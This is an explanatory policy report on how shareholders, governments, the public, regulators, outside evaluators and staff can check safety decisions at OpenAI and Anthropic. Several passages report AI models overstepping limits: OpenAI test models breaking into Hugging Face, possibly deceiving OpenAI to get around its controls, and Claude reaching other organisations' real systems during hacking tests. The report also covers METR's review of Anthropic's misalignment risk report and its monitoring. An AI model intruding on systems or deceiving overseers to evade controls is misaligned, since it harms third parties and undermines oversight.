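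The release of a model that can hack well-protected systems clearly counts as a safety decision. OpenAI's choice to restart its hacking tests after the server crash in July is a less obvious case. The company needed to ignore the cost of delay, and perhaps get the committee's approval, only if that choice was a safety decision rather than routine engineering. Not For Private Gain also asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and calls it unfortunate that the rule doesn't explicitly extend to lobbying, where the company's profits and the public's interests can easily diverge.

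OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the contract between the Foundation and the company, and publishing the 2024 resolution on the committee's authority would also help. Some secrecy about models is reasonable, since a detailed account of why the committee delayed a model might help hackers, but that reason doesn't apply to a document that only sets out who can approve what.

The lack of staff is easier to fix than the overlap. The memorandum gives the Foundation's board the final say if the two organisations disagree about what support the Foundation needs, so the board could insist on a team of testers who report to Kolter. The obstacle may be that OpenAI's leaders don't see safety as the Foundation's job. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization".

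### The Foundation's own money

The Foundation's stake gives it a financial reason to want OpenAI to grow. In December 2026 it became the largest charity in the US, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. If nearly all of that is OpenAI stock, the Foundation looks financially more like a founder with everything in one company than a diversified owner, and a safety delay that lowered OpenAI's value by 4% would cost it about $6.7 billion.

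It also holds a warrant, a right to receive more stock later, which pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 16.6% a year. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could bias the SSC towards speed. A six-month delay would matter little over 15 years if OpenAI then grew as before, but it could matter a lot if customers left for good.

The Foundation's directors don't get this money themselves, so their position is very different from a founder's. They could still persuade themselves that a release was worth the risk because the profits would pay for medical research. Taylor (2025) writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that the more OpenAI succeeds, the more the nonprofit's stake will be worth for its charitable work. The mission-only rule should keep shareholders' financial interests, including the Foundation's, out of safety decisions, but nobody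 can check what a director was thinking about when they voted.

The Foundation could remove most of this conflict by selling its ordinary stock and buying an index fund. It would keep control through its Class N shares and have the same financial reasons for caution as other diversified owners. A sale that large would take years and might lower the share price, and the Foundation would give up some of the gains if OpenAI kept growing.

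Critics also question whether the Foundation got enough. Aguilar and Bracy say no independent appraiser confirmed that a 26% stake was a fair exchange for what it gave up. But Delaware hired an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyse the deal, and OpenAI says the nonprofit's directors had independent financial advisers. The dispute matters for the Foundation's charitable work but has little effect on safety, because Class N carries the same power however much ordinary stock the Foundation owns.

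### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and helped fund its early years, argued in a federal lawsuit that Altman and others had betrayed its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in California in spring 2026.

It has not taken control away from the Foundation or reversed the restructuring. Four months after Kolter testified, Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation still held its Class N stock and its power over the board, and that OpenAI had not amended the company's charter since the restructuring.

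The lawsuit has benefited the public mainly by revealing information, including Kolter's testimony and the documents on directors' financial interests. The attorneys general may have learned the same things in private, but their agreement didn't require OpenAI to publish them. Outsiders can't count on another lawsuit to reveal this kind of information. Few people can afford one, and Musk owns a competitor that would benefit if OpenAI had to slow down.

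### Why OpenAI put off its stock market listing

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing. A confidential filing lets the SEC review a company's documents before the public sees them. OpenAI said it had announced the filing because "we expect it to leak". It had not chosen a date for the listing, and said some of the things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company", as Fortune reported.

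In September, OpenAI ruled out going public in 2026, and Altman pointed to the risks of AI, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). He had already told TIME that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum", a remark ThePrint quoted.

Altman's reason is plausible. OpenAI had just paused part of its training, and a listed company would have had to explain such a pause to shareholders while its stock price moved by the minute. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* also predicts that a listing would increase the pressure on OpenAI to make money.

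But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait. In June, Business Today's *OpenAI may delay IPO to 2027 as Sam Altman holds firm* (2026) reported that the company might postpone the listing because Altman would not compromise on a valuation of up to $1 trillion. By August, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, against roughly $40 billion for OpenAI, which would have made that valuation harder to get. Postponing a listing is also a fairly easy way to show caution, since it doesn't hold back any model, and OpenAI had released Astra less than two weeks earlier.

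OpenAI would face pressure from investors even if it stayed private, because its employees and backers already own stock and want it to rise, as they did in 2023. New public shareholders couldn't elect directors as long as Class N survived the listing, so they would influence the company mostly through the stock price.

A listing would also require OpenAI to publish a prospectus, and investors could sue if it misled them about safety. Shareholders would need a much smaller stake than they do now to bring a balancing suit. Aguilar and Bracy want the SEC to delay the listing until OpenAI fully discloses its governance risks, including the conflicts between its two boards. They argue that this would protect investors, but the disclosure would also help anyone judge whether the SSC can do its job.

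Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that Class N and the committee's contract will both survive a listing. Investors might pay more for the stock if the Foundation had less control over the company. If OpenAI's bankers asked it to weaken Class N for that reason, the Foundation's board would have to approve the change, and nine of that board's 11 members also sit on the company's board. The attorneys general would then have at least 21 days to decide whether to go to court.

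## What say can the public have through government shares or public consultation?

State attorneys general can sue OpenAI, but they have no seat on its board and no vote on its models. A government that owned part of the company might have both. In June 2026, President Donald Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders each proposed that the US government own stock in the leading AI developers. The developers have also used surveys and discussion groups to ask the public how their models should behave.

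### How a golden share works

A golden share is a small stake, often a single share, that lets its holder veto certain company decisions. Governments have mostly used them to keep some control over companies they were privatising. Britain has one in the arms maker BAE Systems and France has one in Thales (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025, *Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*). The US government got its first in June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel.

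The share pays no dividends, and the government can't sell it. It lets the government appoint one director and block U.S. Steel from:

- cutting the roughly $11 billion that Nippon promised to invest by 2028;
- changing its name, moving its headquarters or leaving the US legally;
- moving production or jobs abroad;
- making significant purchases of competing American businesses;
- closing or idling plants in certain cases.

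Trump personally holds the veto while he is president. U.S. Steel needs written consent from him or his designee during that time, and consent from the Treasury and Commerce departments when he is not president (S&P Global, 2025). Under the company's charter, anything it does without the required consent is void from the start, according to *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* in The Deep Dive.

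Trump used this power within three months. In early September 2025, U.S. Steel told 800 workers in Granite City, Illinois, that their plant would stop operating in November. Fortune (2025) reported that Trump had halted the plan, and Associated Press' *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* reported that the White House had confirmed this. U.S. Steel reversed its decision, although it owned the plant and the government had invested nothing in the company.

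The best argument for a golden share is that it lets a government block a few dangerous decisions without running the business. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a Harvard Law Review article, adds that a golden share is more flexible than a fixed rule. A rule against closing plants applies even when closing one makes sense, but a government with a veto can hear the company's reasons and allow the closure. Even so, according to the article, golden shares are likely to be the right answer only rarely.

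Newsio (2025) reported that David McCall, president of the United Steelworkers union, objected that Trump had "assumed a startling degree of personal power over a corporation". Trump's (2025) *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* partly supports that description. In it, he wrote that he held the share himself, named a Commerce Department official to exercise its powers and appointed a lawyer from the same department to the board. Both lose their roles if they leave the government, unless he decides otherwise. An official who wanted to veto something the president liked could therefore lose the role quickly.

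### Power without profit, and profit without power

The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is nearly the opposite. In August 2025, Intel agreed to give the government about 10% of its stock in return for $8.9 billion, mostly from grants the government had already promised it. The government gains if the stock rises, but it gets no board seat or special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

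China's government has used small stakes in companies for control. In 2021, a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which holds licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The stake came with one of the subsidiary's three board seats. The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that the government had taken a similar stake in a unit of Alibaba and was discussing one with Tencent. People usually call these stakes special management shares. The government appears to want them mainly to influence what the companies publish.

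The Chinese government's shares show how little stock a government needs if the terms are right. Many people would distrust the idea, because a government-appointed director who can block a dangerous model can also press a company to block criticism of the government. It is hard to tell how much the shares add to the state's influence in China, since it already licenses these companies and can punish them in other ways.

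The stakes proposed for American AI developers in 2026 vary just as much:

| Stake | Size | Financial gain for the government | Power over the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Steel | One special share | None | One director and a veto over listed matters |
| Intel | About 10% | Yes | Votes with the board on most matters |
| ByteDance's Chinese subsidiary | 1% | Small | One of three directors |
| OpenAI's reported proposal | 5% | Yes | None reported |
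| Sanders's bill | 50% | Yes, with yearly payments to the public | Voting shares and equal representation on the board |

The U.S. Steel arrangement has one clear safety advantage over a large ordinary stake. Because the government would earn nothing from the AI company, it would not lose money by delaying a model.

### What would a golden share in an AI developer do?

Suppose the US government had held a golden share in OpenAI in 2026 that let it veto the release of any model the company rated Critical. OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming that rating, so the government would have had only those two days to study the test results, unless the share's terms also required OpenAI to warn it in August, when the company first suspected the rating. Officials had far more time in the U.S. Steel case, because the company had planned to stop work at Granite City about two months after telling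 its workers.

OpenAI would also have decided whether the veto applied, because it rates its own models. A company that wanted to avoid a veto could rate a model one level lower. The terms could prevent this by letting an outside tester decide, or by covering every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. They would also need to cover training and internal use, since the models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing.

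Declaring a model release void would be less useful than declaring a plant closure void. OpenAI could withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it couldn't undo any hacking users had already done with it. If a company had published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, neither the company nor the government could get them back.

With the right terms, a golden share could pass most of the five tests of leverage. It could give its holder timely information and a binding veto, and neither management nor the other shareholders could take the share away. It is less clear whether the government would use it for safety.

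The government's only known use of its U.S. Steel share was to keep a plant running. If it copied that share's terms for an AI company, the clause about idling plants could become a rule against training pauses like the one OpenAI took for two weeks in August. The Pentagon has already punished Anthropic for limiting how the military could use Claude. A president who thought AI safety was slowing the country down could use a golden share to stop a developer from adding similar limits.

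A future president might have the opposite view, and voters could choose one for that reason. Elections do provide accountability, but only every four years. Splitting the power would reduce the danger of misuse. For example, an independent agency could hold the share and publish its reasons for each veto. It could be allowed to veto only releases and changes that weaken safeguards, so nobody could use the share to demand a faster launch.

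The government couldn't easily impose a golden share on most AI developers under the law it used for U.S. Steel. That law lets a government committee review foreign purchases of American businesses and set conditions on those purchases. No foreign company is trying to buy OpenAI or Anthropic, which are both American, so they would have to agree to a golden share or Congress would have to pass a new law.

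### Trump's and Altman's proposals

On June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Under one version, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund", while Anthropic was not taking part, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had not said how much stock it wanted or how it would use the stock. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favored a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the stock to help pay for Trump Accounts, the government's savings accounts for children.

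In July, the Financial Times reported that Altman was floating a plan for leading AI companies to give 5% of their stock to US sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). There is no sign that the plan included any power over safety.

Ordinary stock alone wouldn't give the government that power. OpenAI's ordinary shareholders don't elect directors, and at Anthropic the founders would keep 50.1% of the general vote no matter how many Class A shares the government received. With a 5% stake, the government could ask for meetings, as any large investor can, but a company would probably agree to meet with it even without the stake.

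The stake could even weaken safety rules. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the problem of regulatory conflicts, since the government would own part of the companies it is supposed to regulate. A strict rule that lowered their share prices would cost the government money. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want this kind of deal as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. Altman may also sincerely want to share the wealth from AI.

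Foreign governments own stock in these companies. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, co-led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February 2026, and funds from Qatar and Abu Dhabi also took part. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI too. Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff in a 2025 memo, which Wired published, that he wanted Gulf money without giving the investors leverage over the company. No public evidence suggests that any of these funds has a say over model releases. If one did, it would answer to a foreign government, and a Gulf fund would answer to rulers whom the public can't vote out.

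### Sanders's bill to take half

Sanders's plan is the only one of the three with an explicit role in slowing AI down. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would require any AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales to pay a one-time tax in stock, according to Roll Call (2026). The government would then own half of each company. Companies that reached the threshold later would also have to hand over stock, and large companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI operations, Quartz (2026) reports.

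The president would nominate, and the Senate would confirm, a seven-member commission to manage the fund. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, the commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt Americans. Sanders says there that the public must be able to "slow it down". Releasing a dangerous model would seem to be a decision the commission could block, though it would have to decide what counts as hurting Americans.

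A government that owns half the stock can have less than half the votes. Suppose an AI company split off from Meta, kept Meta's voting structure and paid the tax by issuing new shares with one vote each. Zuckerberg's 14% of the old stock, at ten votes a share, would give him about 43% of all votes, and the government would have about 31%. The government could outvote him only with help from other shareholders.

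In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also calls for equal representation on each company's board. With half the directors, the government could usually block a release by forcing a tie, but only if the release came before the board. It would need one more vote to order management to do something new, such as testing a model for longer.

The fund would also pay every American more than $1,000 a year. That figure fits the rest of the plan, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million people. But the payments would give voters a reason to want AI companies to grow. If a long delay lowered the fund's value by 4%, each person's payment would drop by about $41 a year.

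Most people would probably accept smaller payments from publicly held shares to avoid a serious accident, because the accident would hurt them too. Their interests would be closer to the public's than those of a founder or a typical shareholder, who owns far more stock. People would feel pressure to put the payments ahead of safety if the payments grew, or if they came to depend on the money and didn't believe the danger was real.

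*How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics of government stakes overlook their civic benefits. An owner does have a stronger claim to be heard by a company than someone who is only affected by its decisions. A seven-member commission would also be easier to find and question than a company's internal safety panel. But the president would nominate all seven members, so the commission's independence would depend on how long they served and whether a president could fire them.

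The bill had no official cosponsors when Sanders released it, and Roll Call considered it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. None of these proposals for American public ownership appears to have become law or led to a deal with a leading AI developer.

### Asking the public to write the rules

Company-run consultation is much easier to set up, because it requires no stock or new law. The case for it is that a few thousand employees, most of them in California, shouldn't decide alone how a product used by over a billion people talks about religion, politics or suicide. The employees have no special authority on these questions, and ordinary people may notice problems they miss.

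In 2023, Anthropic ran the most direct trial of public consultation. Together with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, it asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI chatbot should follow. Participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and statements without broad support, and turned the rest into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model.

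They then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The two constitutions shared only about half of their ideas, and the public's put more weight on being impartial and accessible. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and disability, and did about as well on language and maths. This is good evidence that ordinary people can write usable rules and that following them needn't make a model worse.

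But Anthropic didn't replace its commercial model with the public's version. In 2024 it announced that it had added one principle from the project, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. That was a real change to a widely used product, but a small result from 1,127 statements, and Anthropic alone decided which principle to use.

OpenAI took a broader approach, offering ten grants of $100,000 in 2023 for experiments in democratic decision-making about AI. It received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. One winner, the Meaning Alignment Institute, asked 500 Americans how ChatGPT should answer divisive questions, including one from a girl considering an abortion. Participants described the values they thought a wise answer would reflect, then compared them with other people's, rather than voting on answers. About 89% felt the process had represented them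 well.

Other teams had more trouble. Some found that people's views changed often, even from day to day, and that people with poor internet access were hard to recruit. OpenAI had said from the start that the experiments would not bind it, at least for now.

Meta has used larger groups and longer discussions. It works with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which recruits a representative sample, gives people briefing materials, lets them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and surveys them before and after. The aim is to find out what people would think if they had time to learn about an issue. In Meta's first big Community Forum, in 2022, more than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. A 2023 forum on generative AI had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.

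In the second forum, most participants in each country would let chatbots use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users knew about it. Meta could easily accept this view because it mostly matched what an AI company would want. A better test would be a forum that asked Meta to give up something profitable.

### What the companies do now

OpenAI's later work has had a clearer effect on its products. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank answers from its models and explain their choices. It compared the results with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found that people mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI's staff decided whether to change it. They adopted some changes but turned down a request for more political content tailored to particular groups, because of the danger of mass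 persuasion.

OpenAI may well have been right about that, since a company shouldn't necessarily do whatever 1,000 people prefer, especially if doing so could harm others. But the example also shows that OpenAI had the final say.

Anthropic now seems to rely more on experts and interviews. Before publishing a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it asked outside specialists and earlier versions of Claude for comments. It also had Claude interview about 81,000 users about their hopes and fears for AI. That group was far larger than the one in 2023, but the users didn't write or vote on the rules. Stanford has extended its forums beyond Meta with a joint project on AI agents that also involves Cohere, Oracle and PayPal.

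These consultations all concern how a model behaves, and some of that matters for safety: a rule about how to answer someone who mentions suicide could save lives. But none of them covered whether a company should release a particular model, or how much testing it should do first. OpenAI's rules for those decisions are in its Preparedness Framework, not the Model Spec. Someone could have all their suggestions for Astra's behavior accepted and still have no influence on its release.

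Ordinary people have one advantage over most shareholders and employees, since they would suffer from an accident and usually have little to gain from an early release. Consultation does badly on the other four tests. Participants learn about a model only what the organisers tell them. The company can ignore their answers or stop consulting them, and it usually pays for the exercise and chooses the questions. Critics therefore worry that consultation lets a company claim public support without giving up any power.

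### Could a public panel have a say over releases?

A panel of 1,000 people couldn't have decided on Astra in two days. They would have needed to understand the test results, some of which could help hackers, and OpenAI would have had to trust all 1,000 people to keep the details secret.

Members of the public could decide on general rules long before a company has to decide on a particular release. For example, a panel could spend several weekends in January discussing what a company should have to prove before releasing a model that can break into well-protected hospitals without human help. Some people might want a six-month delay so hospitals could fix their systems. Others might prefer a quick release to the hospitals' own security teams. These are choices about who should bear a risk, which people can make without being engineers.

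Experts would still have to judge in September whether the model met the panel's conditions. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee could make that judgment, since it already has the power to halt a release. Anthropic's trustees could use the answer when choosing directors or reviewing risk reports. The panel would give these small groups a public standard, and outsiders could check whether they had followed it.

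Even then, OpenAI or Anthropic could drop the standard when it became expensive. To prevent this at OpenAI, the Foundation could write the standard into its contract with the company and require notice to California's attorney general before any change. A golden share could protect a similar rule more strongly by letting a public body veto any release that failed to meet the panel's conditions.

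## Do regulators, outside evaluators and staff have more leverage than shareholders?

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by shutting both models down for every customer. The government had this effect without owning a golden share in the company. No shareholder vote or lawsuit appears to have had a comparable effect on an AI model.

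The alternatives to shareholders include outside evaluators and employees as well as regulators. Evaluators test models and check developers' safety claims. Employees often see problems before anyone else does, and they can refuse to work on a model or tell outsiders what they know.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

On June 2, Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It told security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a framework for access to models before release. Developers could ask whether an unreleased model was powerful enough to qualify for the framework, according to Reddy in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. They would then give the government access to qualifying models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*,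 2026). The order made participation voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Just Security, a legal affairs site, pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used its existing power to impose export controls. These controls normally stop companies from sending sensitive technology abroad, but they can also cover foreigners inside the United States. Its June 12 directive applied to every foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling the models for everyone, presumably because it couldn't check each user's nationality.

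Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the controls on June 30 after a review of its national security concerns. Anthropic began restoring access the next day, 19 days after the directive.

This is the clearest case of an outsider overriding a developer's release decision. Anthropic's shareholders could not have done it, because they don't vote on releases. But the government acted only after Anthropic had released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, so people had already had a chance to misuse it. It is much harder to say whether either model was safer on July 1 than on June 12.

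On June 26, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, instead of opening it to everyone as planned. Altman called this "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI agreed because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. If so, the government influenced both companies by using its power once.

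### Can the government be trusted with this power?

The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank, but people with quite different politics also call the system involuntary licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) did so on the day of the GPT-5.6 launch. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but has not published it. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials still would not discuss the framework's contents.

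Secrecy makes it hard to know what motivates a decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials weren't especially frightened by Fable 5 and wanted to punish Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. The Center for American Progress accepts that the withdrawal may have been legitimate. It worries more about future uses of the same power. A president could, for example, hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested. Without published rules, nobody outside the government could easily detect this.

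The classified test measures hacking, so a model could pass it and still be able to help someone make a biological weapon. Expertise is another weakness, because the government competes with AI companies for the few people who understand these models well. It lost Paul Christiano's help with model evaluations, for example, when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Even so, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the test as real progress, since any workable licensing system would need a way to tell when a model has become dangerous.

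These objections are mostly about how the government used its power. Transformer notes that Anthropic itself has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, but only if the government must disclose the restriction, companies can go to court, and possibly Congress can override it. A company could then challenge a political decision, and the public would at least learn the official reason for it.

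### What the AI laws require

Three laws give regulators clearer duties to enforce, though none of them requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts to apply | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Same threshold | Presumed to pose "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations |
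| Main duty of large developers | Publish and follow a safety framework | Much the same | Test models, and assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
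| Enforced by | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new oversight office | European Commission, through its AI Office |

In California, a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must explain how it will assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of risks from using its models internally.

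The developer writes the framework, so it decides much of what the state can enforce. The law has also given companies a reason to promise less, because it makes their promises enforceable. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complains that the framework Anthropic wrote for compliance has no binding provisions on internal use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises Amodei's reply that the company needs the flexibility. OpenAI's compliance document is also narrower than its older voluntary policy.

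New York's legislature originally went further, passing a bill in 2025 that would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The ban would have let the state challenge a release directly, but now the state mainly checks whether developers have followed and disclosed their own procedures.

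The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty would equal about seven minutes of the payments Anthropic already owes, mostly for computing. A 3% fine under the EU law would be nearly $2 billion for a company with $65 billion in annual revenue. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, so it has the strongest formal powers of these regulators. It gained these enforcement powers only in August 2026 and doesn't appear to have ordered a withdrawal yet.

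Regulators in Europe can also learn about a model earlier, because companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to send the AI Office a safety report, generally before they put the model on the market. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the law itself still applies to it.

California's rule on incidents has a large gap because most of its categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk that came true. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, might count only if the models deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a research institute on AI and the law, argues that voluntary company reports have proven insufficient. He wants mandatory incident reports, a power to investigate and more information about how companies use models internally.

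Congress can also override these state laws, and the companies that state regulators supervise can help write the federal law that removes the regulators' power. Anthropic supported SB 53, but this year it gave Congress a draft bill that would replace significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thinks the draft is stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing.

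### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC can investigate AI companies without an AI-specific law. In October 2026 it confirmed subpoenaing Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an inquiry that began that summer. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the FTC reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

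A subpoena can reach far more than a shareholder's request for board papers. The FTC can subpoena an engineer's emails and question the engineer's boss under oath, and it doesn't need a 3% stake or a fall in the share price to do so.

The FTC's AI safety inquiry has not yet publicly changed a safety decision. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. That would be a bigger effect than any shareholder proposal on AI has had, but it could take years. The agency is also relying on a general law against unfair and deceptive practices, which fits a false claim about safeguards better than an honest decision to release a risky model.

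### What an outside evaluator can see

The best-documented outside evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and reviews developers' risk assessments. Its October 2026 review of Anthropic shows that a skilled outsider can learn a lot about a company but has little power over what it does.

On August 14, Anthropic published a 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) covering its models up to July 15. It said there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model acts on goals its developers didn't intend. In February it had called the risk very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misbehaviour it knew about was unlikely to do great harm, and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment. It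 also argued that if something did go wrong, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage in most cases.

METR agreed with the risk rating in Anthropic's report but not with much of the reasoning behind it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

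This matters more for the next model than for the ones under review. If the risk is low because the models have limited ability, the case for releasing each more capable model is weaker, even if Anthropic's safeguards stay as good as they are now.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Some examples left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. But they could not demand more documents, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change. The review came out more than two months after the report, too late to affect any of the models covered.

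The outside evaluator METR sometimes gets access to a model before its release. For Claude Mythos 5.1, it had ten business days to test the model, along with scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member. METR was not paid for this work, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). An evaluator with this access can warn a company before a release, but the company still decides whether to release the model.

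### Evaluators inside the building

On October 15, Anthropic announced much better terms. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has employee-like access to the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto over what the team publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

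Redactions can still leave outsiders with little to judge. On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and the study discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a decent reason, because a public account of how to automate AI research could be dangerous, but readers have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

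METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR can publish that view and explain it to Anthropic's staff, but it can't order the company to act on it.

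*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic can take away whatever authority it has. Some METR staff also have close social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR acknowledges, and METR works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to give up an audit. Gyges is right about authority, which is the main difference between METR and the bank inspectors to whom Anthropic compares it. The criticism of METR's independence is less convincing after its later reviews, which were blunt about Anthropic's weaknesses.

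METR's involvement also led Anthropic to discover an incident it had missed. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, it found some that this search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

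A shareholder couldn't have prompted that discovery with an ordinary records request, because test transcripts aren't board papers. But METR had an effect only because Anthropic had agreed to share the transcripts. SB 53 requires a large developer to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessment, but doesn't require it to use any. The developers have voluntarily gone a little further by pledging, in an accord with the White House, to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

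### Employees who doubt the models are safe

Employees know about models that regulators and evaluators may never have heard of. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 24, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates.

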